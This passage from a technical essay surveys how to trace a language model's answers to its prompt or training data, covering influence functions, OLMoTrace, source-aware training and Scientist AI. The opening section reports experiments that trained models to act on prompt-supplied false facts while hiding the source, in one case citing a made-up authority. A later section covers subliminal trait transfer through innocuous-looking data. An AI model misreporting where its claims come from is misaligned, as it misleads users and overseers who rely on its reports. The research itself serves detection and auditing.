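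The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in either the answer or the reasoning. On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, even though none of the test facts were in the training data.

This rise occurred because the trained models both accepted more false facts and named the source less often. On the harder evaluations, the original model sometimes accepted a false fact, but it almost always said when the fact came from the prompt. It was less consistent in another test with 80 facts, where it acted on the fact in 30% of its responses and left out the source in 8%. So even without special training, a missing citation didn't reliably mean that the model was using its own knowledge.

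The trained models often did more than omit the source. In one example, a model cited a made-up authority to support the false fact and called the true one outdated. A reader would take such an answer for ordinary parametric knowledge, although the claim was in the prompt. However, the models still cited the prompt fairly often for events after their training data ended, about which they had no earlier belief, and they gave up many of the false facts when a user pushed back.

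Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only if it acted on the fact and never named the tag or the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. This cut citations further. As they point out, the training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believed, so the later belief rates are harder to interpret.

To check more than the models' wording, they translated activations from the middle layers into the words those activations most favoured, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained models, they were no more common for a false fact in the tag than for a true one. This suggests that the trained models didn't internally represent the fact as false. They may still have represented its source, because a model can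 treat a fact as true and retain a trace of having read it. A probe like the one Brink and colleagues trained might have found such a trace, but this experiment measured only signs of falsity.

### How far to trust a reported source

Sutradhar and Roger intend their method for research, not for deployed models, but a developer could accidentally produce a milder version of the same effect. Many people dislike answers that keep repeating "according to the provided documents". If human raters share that dislike, training on their ratings would reward the model for dropping such phrases, whether or not it had relied on the documents.

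A model's statement about where its answer came from needs to be tested before it is trusted, just like a boiling point the model recalls. Developers could test a specific version of the model on questions whose source they control, such as made-up facts that appear only in the prompt and well-known facts that don't appear there. They would have to repeat the test after any further training, because a model can stop saying where its facts came from even if it keeps all its factual knowledge.

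Such a test covers cases where the log, or a second run without the page, would usually show where the answer came from anyway. A self-report would be most useful when the page and the model's memory both give 78 °C, but then no one knows which source the model used, so the self-report can't be scored.

The agent can still log the exchange as "When asked, the model answered that the figure came from page 2". The log supports this label because it contains the model's answer. The label "The figure came from page 2" would need evidence beyond that answer.

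## Tracing an answer back to training documents

If the laboratory agent could establish that its figure of 78 °C came from the weights, a researcher might still ask which documents put it there. Methods that try to answer this are called training data attribution. Some search the training text for the answer's wording. Others estimate how the model would have differed without a given document. (Some developers have instead trained models to name the documents themselves.)

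### Searching for the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search tool for the OLMo models. For the largest of these models, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the text from later stages of training. Suppose an OLMo model writes a 450-token answer about distilling ethanol. OLMoTrace then takes five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear verbatim somewhere in the training text. A run cannot continue past the end of a sentence or begin partway through a word.
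2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, up to 5% of the answer's token count (23 runs here). This favours long runs with uncommon words, so "ethanol boils at about 78" would probably survive and "it is one of the" would not.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
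5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. It is fast because the tool keeps an index of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows each position. To find the longest match for a phrase, the tool looks up where the phrase would fall in the index and compares it with the entries on either side.

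A match proves that a particular document containing those words was in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. A page could list "ethanol boils at about 78 °C" as a common exam mistake about high-altitude laboratories. The model could also have learned the figure from tables that give it as "b.p. 78.3", which the search would miss because the wording differs. GPT-4o rated the top document as on the right topic in only 63% of 98 conversations.

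Still, a match can support a more specific label than "from pretraining, documents unknown". If someone checks the document and finds the figure there, the agent can honestly write "A document in the model's training data gives 78 °C", but not "learned from this document".

The search can also help the agent avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the agent recalls a figure and then fetches a web page that agrees, finding that page in the training corpus would be a good reason not to treat the two as independent. Not finding it would be weaker evidence that they are independent, since the corpus might contain a reworded copy.

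### Estimating a document's influence

Retraining a model without each of millions of documents in turn would take too much computation, so influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applies them to models with up to 52 billion weights. It estimates how the weights, and so the outputs, would change if a given text were added to the training set rather than removed.

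For a training document $z_m$ and a question with its answer $z_q$, the usual score is

$$I(z_m, z_q) = \nabla L(z_q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m)$$

$L$ is the model's error on a piece of text, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list of how fast the error changes as each weight increases. The Hessian, $H$, is a matrix that describes how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, shrinks the document's effect on weights that the rest of the corpus already tightly constrains. The symbol $\top$ means that the formula multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. A positive score means that more training on the document should make the answer more probable.

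Suppose a model has only two weights that matter for the answer "78 °C". Increasing weight 1 makes "78 °C" more likely in any sentence about temperature, while increasing weight 2 makes it more likely only in sentences about ethanol. A handbook page gives the boiling point of ethanol. A recipe page repeats the instruction to keep custard at 78 °C but never mentions ethanol.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
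|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the answer | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient for the handbook page | −1 | −3 |
| Gradient for the recipe page | −3 | 0 |
| Curvature (the diagonal of $H$) | 1 | 4 |

Without the curvature, the handbook page scores $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 8$ and the recipe page scores $2 \times 3 = 6$. But many other pages discuss ethanol, so in this example weight 2 is four times as hard to move as weight 1. Dividing each term by the curvature gives

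$$I_{\text{handbook}} = \frac{2 \times 1}{1} + \frac{2 \times 3}{4} = 3.5, \qquad I_{\text{recipe}} = \frac{2 \times 3}{1} + 0 = 6$$

The recipe page is now the more influential one because it changes a general habit that happens to favour the right answer, while one more statement of a well-known fact changes little. A system that cited the most influential page would therefore give the researcher the custard recipe as its source.

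### Pages that state a fact and pages that influence the answer

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a real model. The team trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages of web text and tried to trace its answers on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. Their influence method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and scales all the gradients to the same length so that long passages do not dominate. The index of these gradients took up 87 terabytes.

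"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a program that searches by meaning. For each fact, the researchers checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts for which a top-ten passage states the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
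|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that a person would accept as a source, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

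Some of the influential passages make sense as evidence for a guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a living professor with the same first name. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia. Other results look like noise. The top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and games.

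The extra training step measures what a passage would do to the finished model, which may differ from what the passage did during training. A page that taught the model a fact early on might have almost no effect now, because the model already predicts it well. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason fewer of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact when it was very common. The share was close to 40% when the fact's two subjects appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, but it dropped when they appeared together in 10,000 or more. The boiling point of ethanol is probably common enough to have this problem.

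Tracing worked even less well for wrong answers. The model gave a wrong answer for 1,592 of the facts, and TrackStar found a passage stating that answer for only 28.5% of them. Many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset expected "comedian". For the other wrong answers, TrackStar mostly found passages that mentioned part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. An auditor tracing an agent's false belief should therefore expect that often no document states it.

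### Why influence estimates can fail

The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error, which happens with simple statistical models but not with language models. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the estimates can disagree with actual retraining and can change with the size of the model or the order of the data. Two training runs on the same documents also produce somewhat different models. The effect of removing one page could easily be smaller than this random variation, so measuring it would require averaging over many runs.

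$H$ is also far too large to calculate exactly, since a model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 8 billion rows and columns. Every practical method approximates it, and small errors in the approximation can become large errors in the scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that the functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to approximation errors, training that hadn't settled, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in the weights doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in behaviour.

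Even an accurate estimate of influence can be close to zero for a page that states the fact. Grosse and colleagues found that influence fell to nearly zero when a text contained the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and its completion. If this holds for the agent's model, a page that reads "78 °C is the boiling point of ethanol" may have done little to teach the model to complete "The boiling point of ethanol is".

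### Newer methods and how researchers checked them

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the answer. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model. It trains one copy for ten steps to make the generated text $\hat{x}$ more probable and the other for ten steps to make it less probable. It then scores each training passage $x$ by how differently the two copies predict it:

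$$I(x; \hat{x}) = \bigl|\,\ell(x, \theta_-) - \ell(x, \theta_+)\,\bigr|$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on the passage, and $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$ are the weights of the two copies. The method assumes that if learning the answer changes how well a model predicts a passage, then learning the passage would have changed the answer.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models that they trained from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts or Project Gutenberg books. They took one training step on the highest-ranked passages and measured the percentage change in the probability of the generated text.

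| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top passage | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 2% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| BM25 | 159% | 57% | 76% | 103% |
| Gecko | 44% | 30% | 128% | 216% |
| TrackStar | 4% | 9% | 62% | 56% |
| DABGO | 134% | 78% | 98% | 355% |

DABGO had the largest effect with ten passages, but word matching did better with a single Wikipedia passage. TrackStar barely beat random choice, although Berdoz and colleagues ran it without one of its corrections. The measure counts changes in either direction, so a passage can score highly by making the text less probable.

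Berdoz and colleagues have better evidence from retraining. For four sentences generated by the Gutenberg model, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages from the training data and trained new models. The new models' error on those sentences rose more when DABGO had chosen the passages than when any other method had. The experiment measures the counterfactual that influence estimates are supposed to predict, but four sentences are a very small sample. The Gutenberg corpus also had only 2 million tokens, and DABGO has to process the whole corpus twice for every answer, which they call impractical for industrial models.

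*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested attribution methods on answers whose correct source was known in advance. It generated 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that do not exist and trained nine open models on them, along with reworded versions. It then asked each model questions about the articles and tested whether the methods could identify the source of its answer. The candidates included decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but left out or changed the relevant facts.

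Their best method was a small neural network trained on other articles from the same set to match answers with sources. It usually used the model's activations as well as the text. On average, it placed a correct source in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven search methods. Its score was 77.2% for plain questions but 17.7% for questions phrased indirectly.

Because the facts were invented, the model could have learned an answer only from the articles that supported it. That makes a good test of search, but in ordinary pretraining the page that supports an answer is often not the one that influenced it. The network was also trained on thousands of answers with known sources, which are not available for ordinary facts such as the boiling point of ethanol. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is not definitive evidence that a document caused an answer.

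Ley and colleagues instead changed the model to make attribution easier. Their design, PRISM, builds each prediction partly from a small number of learned patterns called prototypes. The model's scores for the possible next tokens are

$$\ell = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is how strongly the current text activates it, $r$ is whatever the active prototypes leave unexplained, and $W$ converts each part into scores for tokens. Training keeps each prototype close to real examples in the training text. To estimate which passages influenced a prediction, the program needs to compare only the prototypes that each one used.

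On a model with 124 million weights, this was about 470 times faster than EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. Ley and colleagues found that the rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, which they treat as a reference and not as the truth. This check would not reveal mistakes that both methods make. A separate check compared PRISM's full scores with those from a version that uses fewer computing resources, and about 80% of the passages in the top 5% were the same.

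A prototype is also a group of similar passages rather than a single source. One prototype in a larger PRISM model responds to a passage saying that the Depression lasted until America entered the Second World War, and favours 1945, 1941, 1944, 1939 and 1940. This prototype can explain why the model wrote a year from around the war, but not where the model learned the specific year. An auditor using the model to trace "78 °C" might well end up with a group of passages about temperatures.

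*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces Steerling-8B, a larger model with a similar aim. Its design makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each internal concept contributed to an output, but its training data attribution is much less direct. A program averages the model's representation of a piece of the answer, translates the average into the format of a separate search index, and returns the training passages closest to it. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a scalable proxy for influence, not a causal account. A passage about the boiling point of methanol could rank highly simply because it involves the same concepts as the answer.

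### Causes that do not resemble their effects

All these searches for similar text can miss a document that caused an answer, because the document may not look relevant to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not in a strict numerical format, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. The student came to prefer owls too. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in a version with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

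The number lists caused the preference, but nobody reading them would find any support for it. Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and asked language models to detect the trait, but neither method worked reliably. A text search for "owl" would find nothing. A good influence estimate might rank the lists highly, but an auditor would probably dismiss them as noise, much like the podcast advertisement in the Cadillac example.

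The effect largely depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Cloud and colleagues also prove that one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves such a student towards the teacher. The proof covers only that step, so it doesn't show how much of the trait will remain after ordinary training.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a method of further training that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of its answers naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32, the share fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the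 system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

These results make it less likely that subliminal learning explains much of what a model picks up in pretraining, which adjusts all the weights. The question remains open for the OpenAI models, because OpenAI does not publish how its further training works. The experiments also transferred preferences and bad behaviour, not facts such as boiling points. But the effect, though fragile, shows that a document can cause an output without resembling it, so an attribution can be correct even when the document looks irrelevant.

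### Facts learned from thousands of pages

If 5,000 pages in the corpus give the boiling point of ethanol, the effects of removing each one alone add up to roughly zero, but removing them all together would probably remove the knowledge. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores of individual documents do not add up to the effect of the group.

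An experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues shows how hard it can be to remove a widely spread cause. The team used influence estimates to find the documents that made a small model write toxic text. Leaving out the most influential 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by a third but also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary prediction. When the team instead penalised the most influential short clusters of words during training, which made up about 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. Removing whole documents was less effective because much of the influence came from a few words within them.

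A provenance record may be more useful if it traces beliefs to units larger than a document, such as whole websites. A developer who suspects that a chemistry website spread an error could retrain a small model without that site and see whether the false belief disappears. This could work for an obscure claim that began on one site, if the developer also finds the copies. It would not work for well-known facts about ethanol, because no single site contributes enough to the model's belief.

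### Models whose training data is secret

OLMoTrace works for OLMo because anyone can download the training text. The developer of a closed model could build the same tool, but a laboratory that rents access to the model could not.

Outsiders can partly work around secret weights. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained substitute models on the same data as a target model and used them to estimate influence. This worked well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the target, even if its size differed, but failed when the architecture was different, even if the substitute had also learned from the target's outputs. Even untrained models produced somewhat useful scores. Since those models had learned nothing from the texts, the scores must partly reflect resemblance between the texts.

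All of these experiments relied on full access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues say that without it the task breaks down, because there are no documents to rank. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. The agent's users might learn from a summary that the corpus included chemistry websites, but they could not use it to search for a page or calculate that page's gradient. Developers who build an agent on a closed model can therefore honestly record only "documents unknown", unless the company that trained the model runs the search for them.

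### Using attribution to choose training data

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should mainly help developers decide what to train the next model on. They want it to identify general properties of useful text, which developers could then look for in new documents. If attribution showed that tables with units improve recall of physical constants, for example, developers could apply that finding to any corpus, whereas a list of the pages that influenced one model is of little use for training the next.

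They separate three questions that people often treat as one. For a measure of performance $f$ and trained weights $\theta$, removing document $z$ changes performance by

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ are the weights after training without it. Giving the document slightly more weight asks instead for the rate of change $\partial f / \partial \varepsilon$ as its weight rises from 1 to $1 + \varepsilon$. Replacing the whole mixture of sources $w$ with another mixture $w'$ changes performance by $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$. An estimate of one doesn't answer the others. A page that taught the model a great deal early in training may be worthless later, once the model has learned its contents.

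The argument is attractive because developers can test its predictions. If attribution suggests that a kind of text is useful, they can add more of it and measure the result, whereas checking an influence score for one page about ethanol is too expensive. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that even a successful change would not prove the explanation behind it. They report no new experiments, and they say their position fails if rules found through attribution do not beat simpler ways of choosing text with the same total compute.

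Better training data could help the agent recall facts more accurately, and a test of recalled boiling points would show whether it did. The agent could then cite a higher test score as support for a boiling point it recalled, but it still couldn't name the page the figure came from.

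## Training a model to name the documents it learned from

Ordinary pretraining does not reward a model for learning which document a fact came from. Researchers can try to recover that link afterwards with influence estimates, but these take a lot of compute and give mixed results. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, instead trained a model on documents that each included an identifier, then taught it to follow each answer with the identifier of a supporting document. The prompt contains only the question, so the model produces both the answer and the identifier from its weights.

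### From a document to a cited answer

Khalifa and colleagues used invented facts so that they would know the correct source of each one. Their corpus, BioCite, has 100,000 short documents. Each document mixes facts about two to four fictitious people, and each fact appears in only one document. One example shows the steps:

1. A document contains eight sentences about four people, including "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams."
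2. Its identifier is "bro-goo-aus-joh", the first three letters of the surnames Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston in random order.
3. The researchers insert the identifier after every sentence. The model trains on this text by predicting each next token, so it learns to predict the identifier too.
4. Further training on sample questions teaches the model to give an answer and then an identifier. These samples cover only half of the documents.
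5. Someone asks "Where does Lora Johnston work?" The model writes "Microsoft Teams" and then "bro-goo-aus-joh".

The important test used questions about the other half of the documents, so the model could have learned their identifiers only from the documents themselves. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, answered 88.8% of these questions correctly. For those correct answers, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. The surname in the question reveals part of the identifier, but this explains little of the result, because the model still scored 39.8% with random eight-digit identifiers.

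### Where the identifier goes and what it costs

The model did poorly on this test when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that an identifier at the end teaches the model to produce it after a whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence fixes this, though it adds about 80% more training tokens. The researchers also found that a single identifier at the end works if the model first answers the question (for example, "Microsoft Teams") and then recites the rest of the document from memory until it reaches the identifier.

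The model also needed to see several versions of each document, with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other, randomly chosen documents improved its answers but not its citations. That makes sense because the copies give the model more practice with the fact but not with the link to any one identifier. Unfortunately, the web is more like the set of documents with copied facts, since a well-known fact appears on many different pages.

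To measure the damage to the model's general ability, Khalifa and colleagues tracked its perplexity on Wikipedia text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, perplexity is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity rose even without identifiers, because BioCite's stock sentences are unlike ordinary prose. It rose most when the identifier followed every sentence, and rose less in the version that recited the document.

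### Real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with invented documents that no model had seen before. The corpus had about 390 million tokens. They identified each document by its title because a model memorised titles better than numbers. A language model wrote titles for web pages that lacked a good one and renamed duplicates.

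Passive Indexing, the simpler method, puts a document's title after each piece of its text. Active Indexing adds questions and answers that a language model writes from the documents. Suppose the corpus includes a page called "Properties of Common Solvents". A "forward" example might ask what boiling point that page gives for ethanol, so the model practises going from a title to a fact. A "backward" example might ask for a comparison of ethanol and acetone, with an answer that draws on several pages and cites a title after each claim. Here the model practises going from a fact to a title. The added text came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the size of the original corpus.

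The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct. A citation counted as correct in the first two sets of questions if the document supported the claim, and in the last two if it matched the document the question came from.

| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no indexing | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
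| Qwen2.5-7B, Passive Indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Active Indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Active Indexing | 23.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Active Indexing | 40.9 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1, three worked examples | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

For the 7B and 14B models, citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support, was within about a point of citation precision. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked on BioCite, barely helped on real text. Real questions often paraphrase a document or combine several parts of it, so the model cannot rely on having seen the same sentence next to the title.

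The comparison with GPT-4.1 is unfair in one respect. The software restricted the Qwen models to titles in the corpus, but the researchers could not restrict GPT-4.1 this way, and it could not have learned titles that another model had made up.

Larger models cited better. In a separate experiment on the invented documents, precision was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the original. But nobody has shown that this works for a corpus of trillions of tokens, where even doubling the text would be very expensive. Khalifa and colleagues suggest adding identifiers only to sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia.

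The identifiers may do little damage to the model's general ability. Training on the invented documents without titles raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 6.7 to 32.2, compared with 54.3 for Passive Indexing and 26.5 for Active Indexing. Most of the damage seems to come from further training on a narrow set of documents, and a developer could avoid that by including identifiers in the original pretraining.

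### Recalling a title or guessing it

The model with no indexing still cited Wikipedia correctly 20% of the time. It had probably memorised many titles in its original pretraining, but it could also guess them, since an article's title is usually the name of its subject. For example, after answering a question about ethanol, it could cite "Ethanol" without remembering the page.

Huang and colleagues checked whether the model was guessing the titles of the invented documents from their resemblance to the question and answer. They ranked all 6,822 titles by this resemblance, and the correct title came 208th on average. The model's precision was 56% when the correct title was among the closest matches and still 40% when it was among the most distant. So guessing helped, but the model had also learned links between facts and titles.

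After many repetitions of Passive Indexing, a model could name a document's title 75% of the time when given the whole document, but only 6% of the time when given just a question and its own answer. With Active Indexing, the figures were 95% and 54%.

### Naming a dataset or a website

In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset an answer came from, which is a much coarser source than a document. When a developer puts a special marker before the prompt, the model adds a dataset tag to its answer. With five datasets, about 96% of the tags were correct on new questions. But Mo and colleagues also trained a separate, smaller model to sort text by dataset, and it got about 98% right. That model hadn't produced the answers, so it must have relied on what the text looked like. A correct tag may therefore show only that an exchange resembles a dataset, not that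 the dataset caused the answer.

The tags can also help with retraction. When a developer put a dataset's tag in the prompt, the model refused nearly all questions related to that dataset and almost no others. This is cruder than a truth maintenance system, because the model would presumably refuse to state a fact even if another dataset also supported it. Mo and colleagues tested up to 199 tags, one for each fictitious author, and leave open whether the method would work with millions. They also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

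*RING* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reciting the right document's title and text from its weights before answering. The reward depends on the longest stretch of recited text that matches the original.

Other developers add sources to pretraining text only to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. Their model, with 1.6 billion weights, matched an ordinarily trained one while using 33% less data. They didn't train it to predict the domains, so it had no practice naming sources. It learned what kind of text tends to follow what kind of domain. On a common-sense test, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's domain and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for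 offensive posts. Even made-up domains improved its scores.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, also tried putting the address after the text, where the model does learn to predict it. This made little difference to the model's average test score, and they didn't test whether it could cite the address for an individual fact. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining a large released model on text that began with labels for its type, language, domain and source. These labels don't show whether a sentence reports an observation or repeats someone's claim. Showing that would require marks within the text.

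### A recalled source is also a belief

The obvious objection to all of these methods is that the source comes from the same weights as the answer. If the laboratory agent's memory that ethanol boils at 78 °C needs support, so does its memory that a certain page gave the figure, and recording both doesn't make either an observation.

Huang and colleagues describe mistakes that show how plausible a wrong source can look. Asked how Boston was improving access to communications technology, a model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which was on a suitable subject but didn't support the answer. Another answer gave the correct date for the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season and cited Wikipedia's article on Copenhagen. The corpus's copy of Wikipedia was from August 2019, so that article can't have been the source.

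Restricting a model to real titles prevents it from inventing one, but it also makes a wrong citation harder to notice, because a search for the title will succeed. Without this restriction, models can often invent references. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four older models for academic references from memory, and could confirm the existence of at most 47.5% of any model's references. Asking more than once helps, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 28.6% to 88.9% for references that a model repeated across runs. But a model could also consistently cite a real document that doesn't support its claim.

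Active Indexing can also teach a model to attribute errors to real documents. In one training example that Huang and colleagues print, a generated answer cites the article on the film director Jack Arnold and adds that the series *Alias Smith and Jones* aired in the 1950s. The series began in 1971.

### What looking up the document establishes

The best reply to the objection is that a reader can check an identifier. A bare "78 °C" gives the researcher nowhere to start, while a title narrows the search to one document. If the laboratory agent's model could name its sources, the researcher might find any of the following:

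- **The document gives 78 °C.** The document supports the figure, which makes this a corroborative attribution. If the list of identifiers covers only training documents, the check also shows that the document was in the training data.
- **The document gives a different figure.** The model may have remembered the right page but the wrong number. In one analysis by Huang and colleagues, 6.2% of examples had a correct citation and a wrong answer. Here the citation lets the reader correct the mistake.
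- **The document doesn't mention the boiling point.** The citation is wrong, but the figure may still be right.

None of these results shows that the document caused the answer, so the check doesn't establish contributive attribution. Huang and colleagues nevertheless argue that a reproduced title is evidence of both support and origin, because Active Indexing trains the model on each fact together with the title of its document. This is reasonable for BioCite, where each fact appears in only one document. It doesn't work for ethanol, because the model would have learned the boiling point from many other pages, most of them before the indexing began. Even on the invented documents, in 7% of examples the model cited a document that supported the answer but was not the one the question came from.

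After a successful check, the agent can honestly write, "The model named this document, which was in its training data and gives 78 °C." It should still count the recollection and the document as one piece of evidence.

The check also requires the corpus, or at least a list that matches titles with documents. Some of the titles in *Cite Pretrain* exist nowhere else, because a language model wrote them. An agent with a good search tool may do better to search before it answers. On the invented documents, Huang and colleagues' system answered 62.2% of questions correctly from well-chosen search results and 31.9% from memory. With much poorer search results, its accuracy fell to 19.8%, but a version that used both those results and its memory reached 36.1%.

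## Marking training text as observation or as someone's claim

A document identifier records where a sentence came from, but not whether the sentence reports a measurement or only repeats what its author believed. Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal non-profit LawZero, would mark that difference throughout a model's training text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to build AI that makes predictions without having goals of its own. Most of the argument for the design concerns goals, but marking the text also changes the evidence behind a model's pretrained beliefs. Ordinary pretraining on a page that repeats a hoax makes the hoax more probable to the model, whereas Scientist AI would treat the page only as evidence that somebody wrote it.

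### Two kinds of record

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term "contextualisation" for rewriting training text into records, each of which must be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act is the event of a named source saying something, stored with the source, venue and time. Records are treated as communication acts by default.

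| Record | Kind |
|---|---|
| The thermometer on still 3 read 78.3 °C at 14:05 on 6 May | Factual observation |
| "Properties of Common Solvents" stated in 2021 that ethanol boils at 78 °C | Communication act |
| The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward | Communication act |
| Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Communication act |

The first two rows are invented for the laboratory agent, and the other two are adapted from the paper. A communication act can be a true record of a false claim. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote, incorrectly, that the Sun revolves around the Earth. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) used an earlier name, the "truthification pipeline", because every statement that comes out of the pipeline is supposed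 to be true. He counted even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

Factual syntax, the form used for observations, can also express a hypothesis that nobody has observed directly, such as "ethanol boils at about 78 °C". The system then estimates the hypothesis's probability. A user can therefore ask either whether ethanol boils at 78 °C or whether a chemistry website would say so. An ordinary language model learns in pretraining to answer something closer to the second question.

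Text written by a chatbot would presumably become a communication act too. Its weight would then depend on how reliable the chatbot is, whereas under Romanchuk and Bondar's rule it could never count as evidence.

### How "A wrote X" becomes evidence for X

Scientist AI treats every statement as a variable that is either true or false. Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement $y$ in context $x$ after taking account of all $n$ records in the dataset $D_n$:

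$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

$P_0$ is the prior, the probability before any records. Given a record that author A claimed X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of why A wrote it. Whether X is true is a latent variable, which the system has to infer because the data never show it directly. Other latent variables might be whether A was joking, selling something or copying another page.

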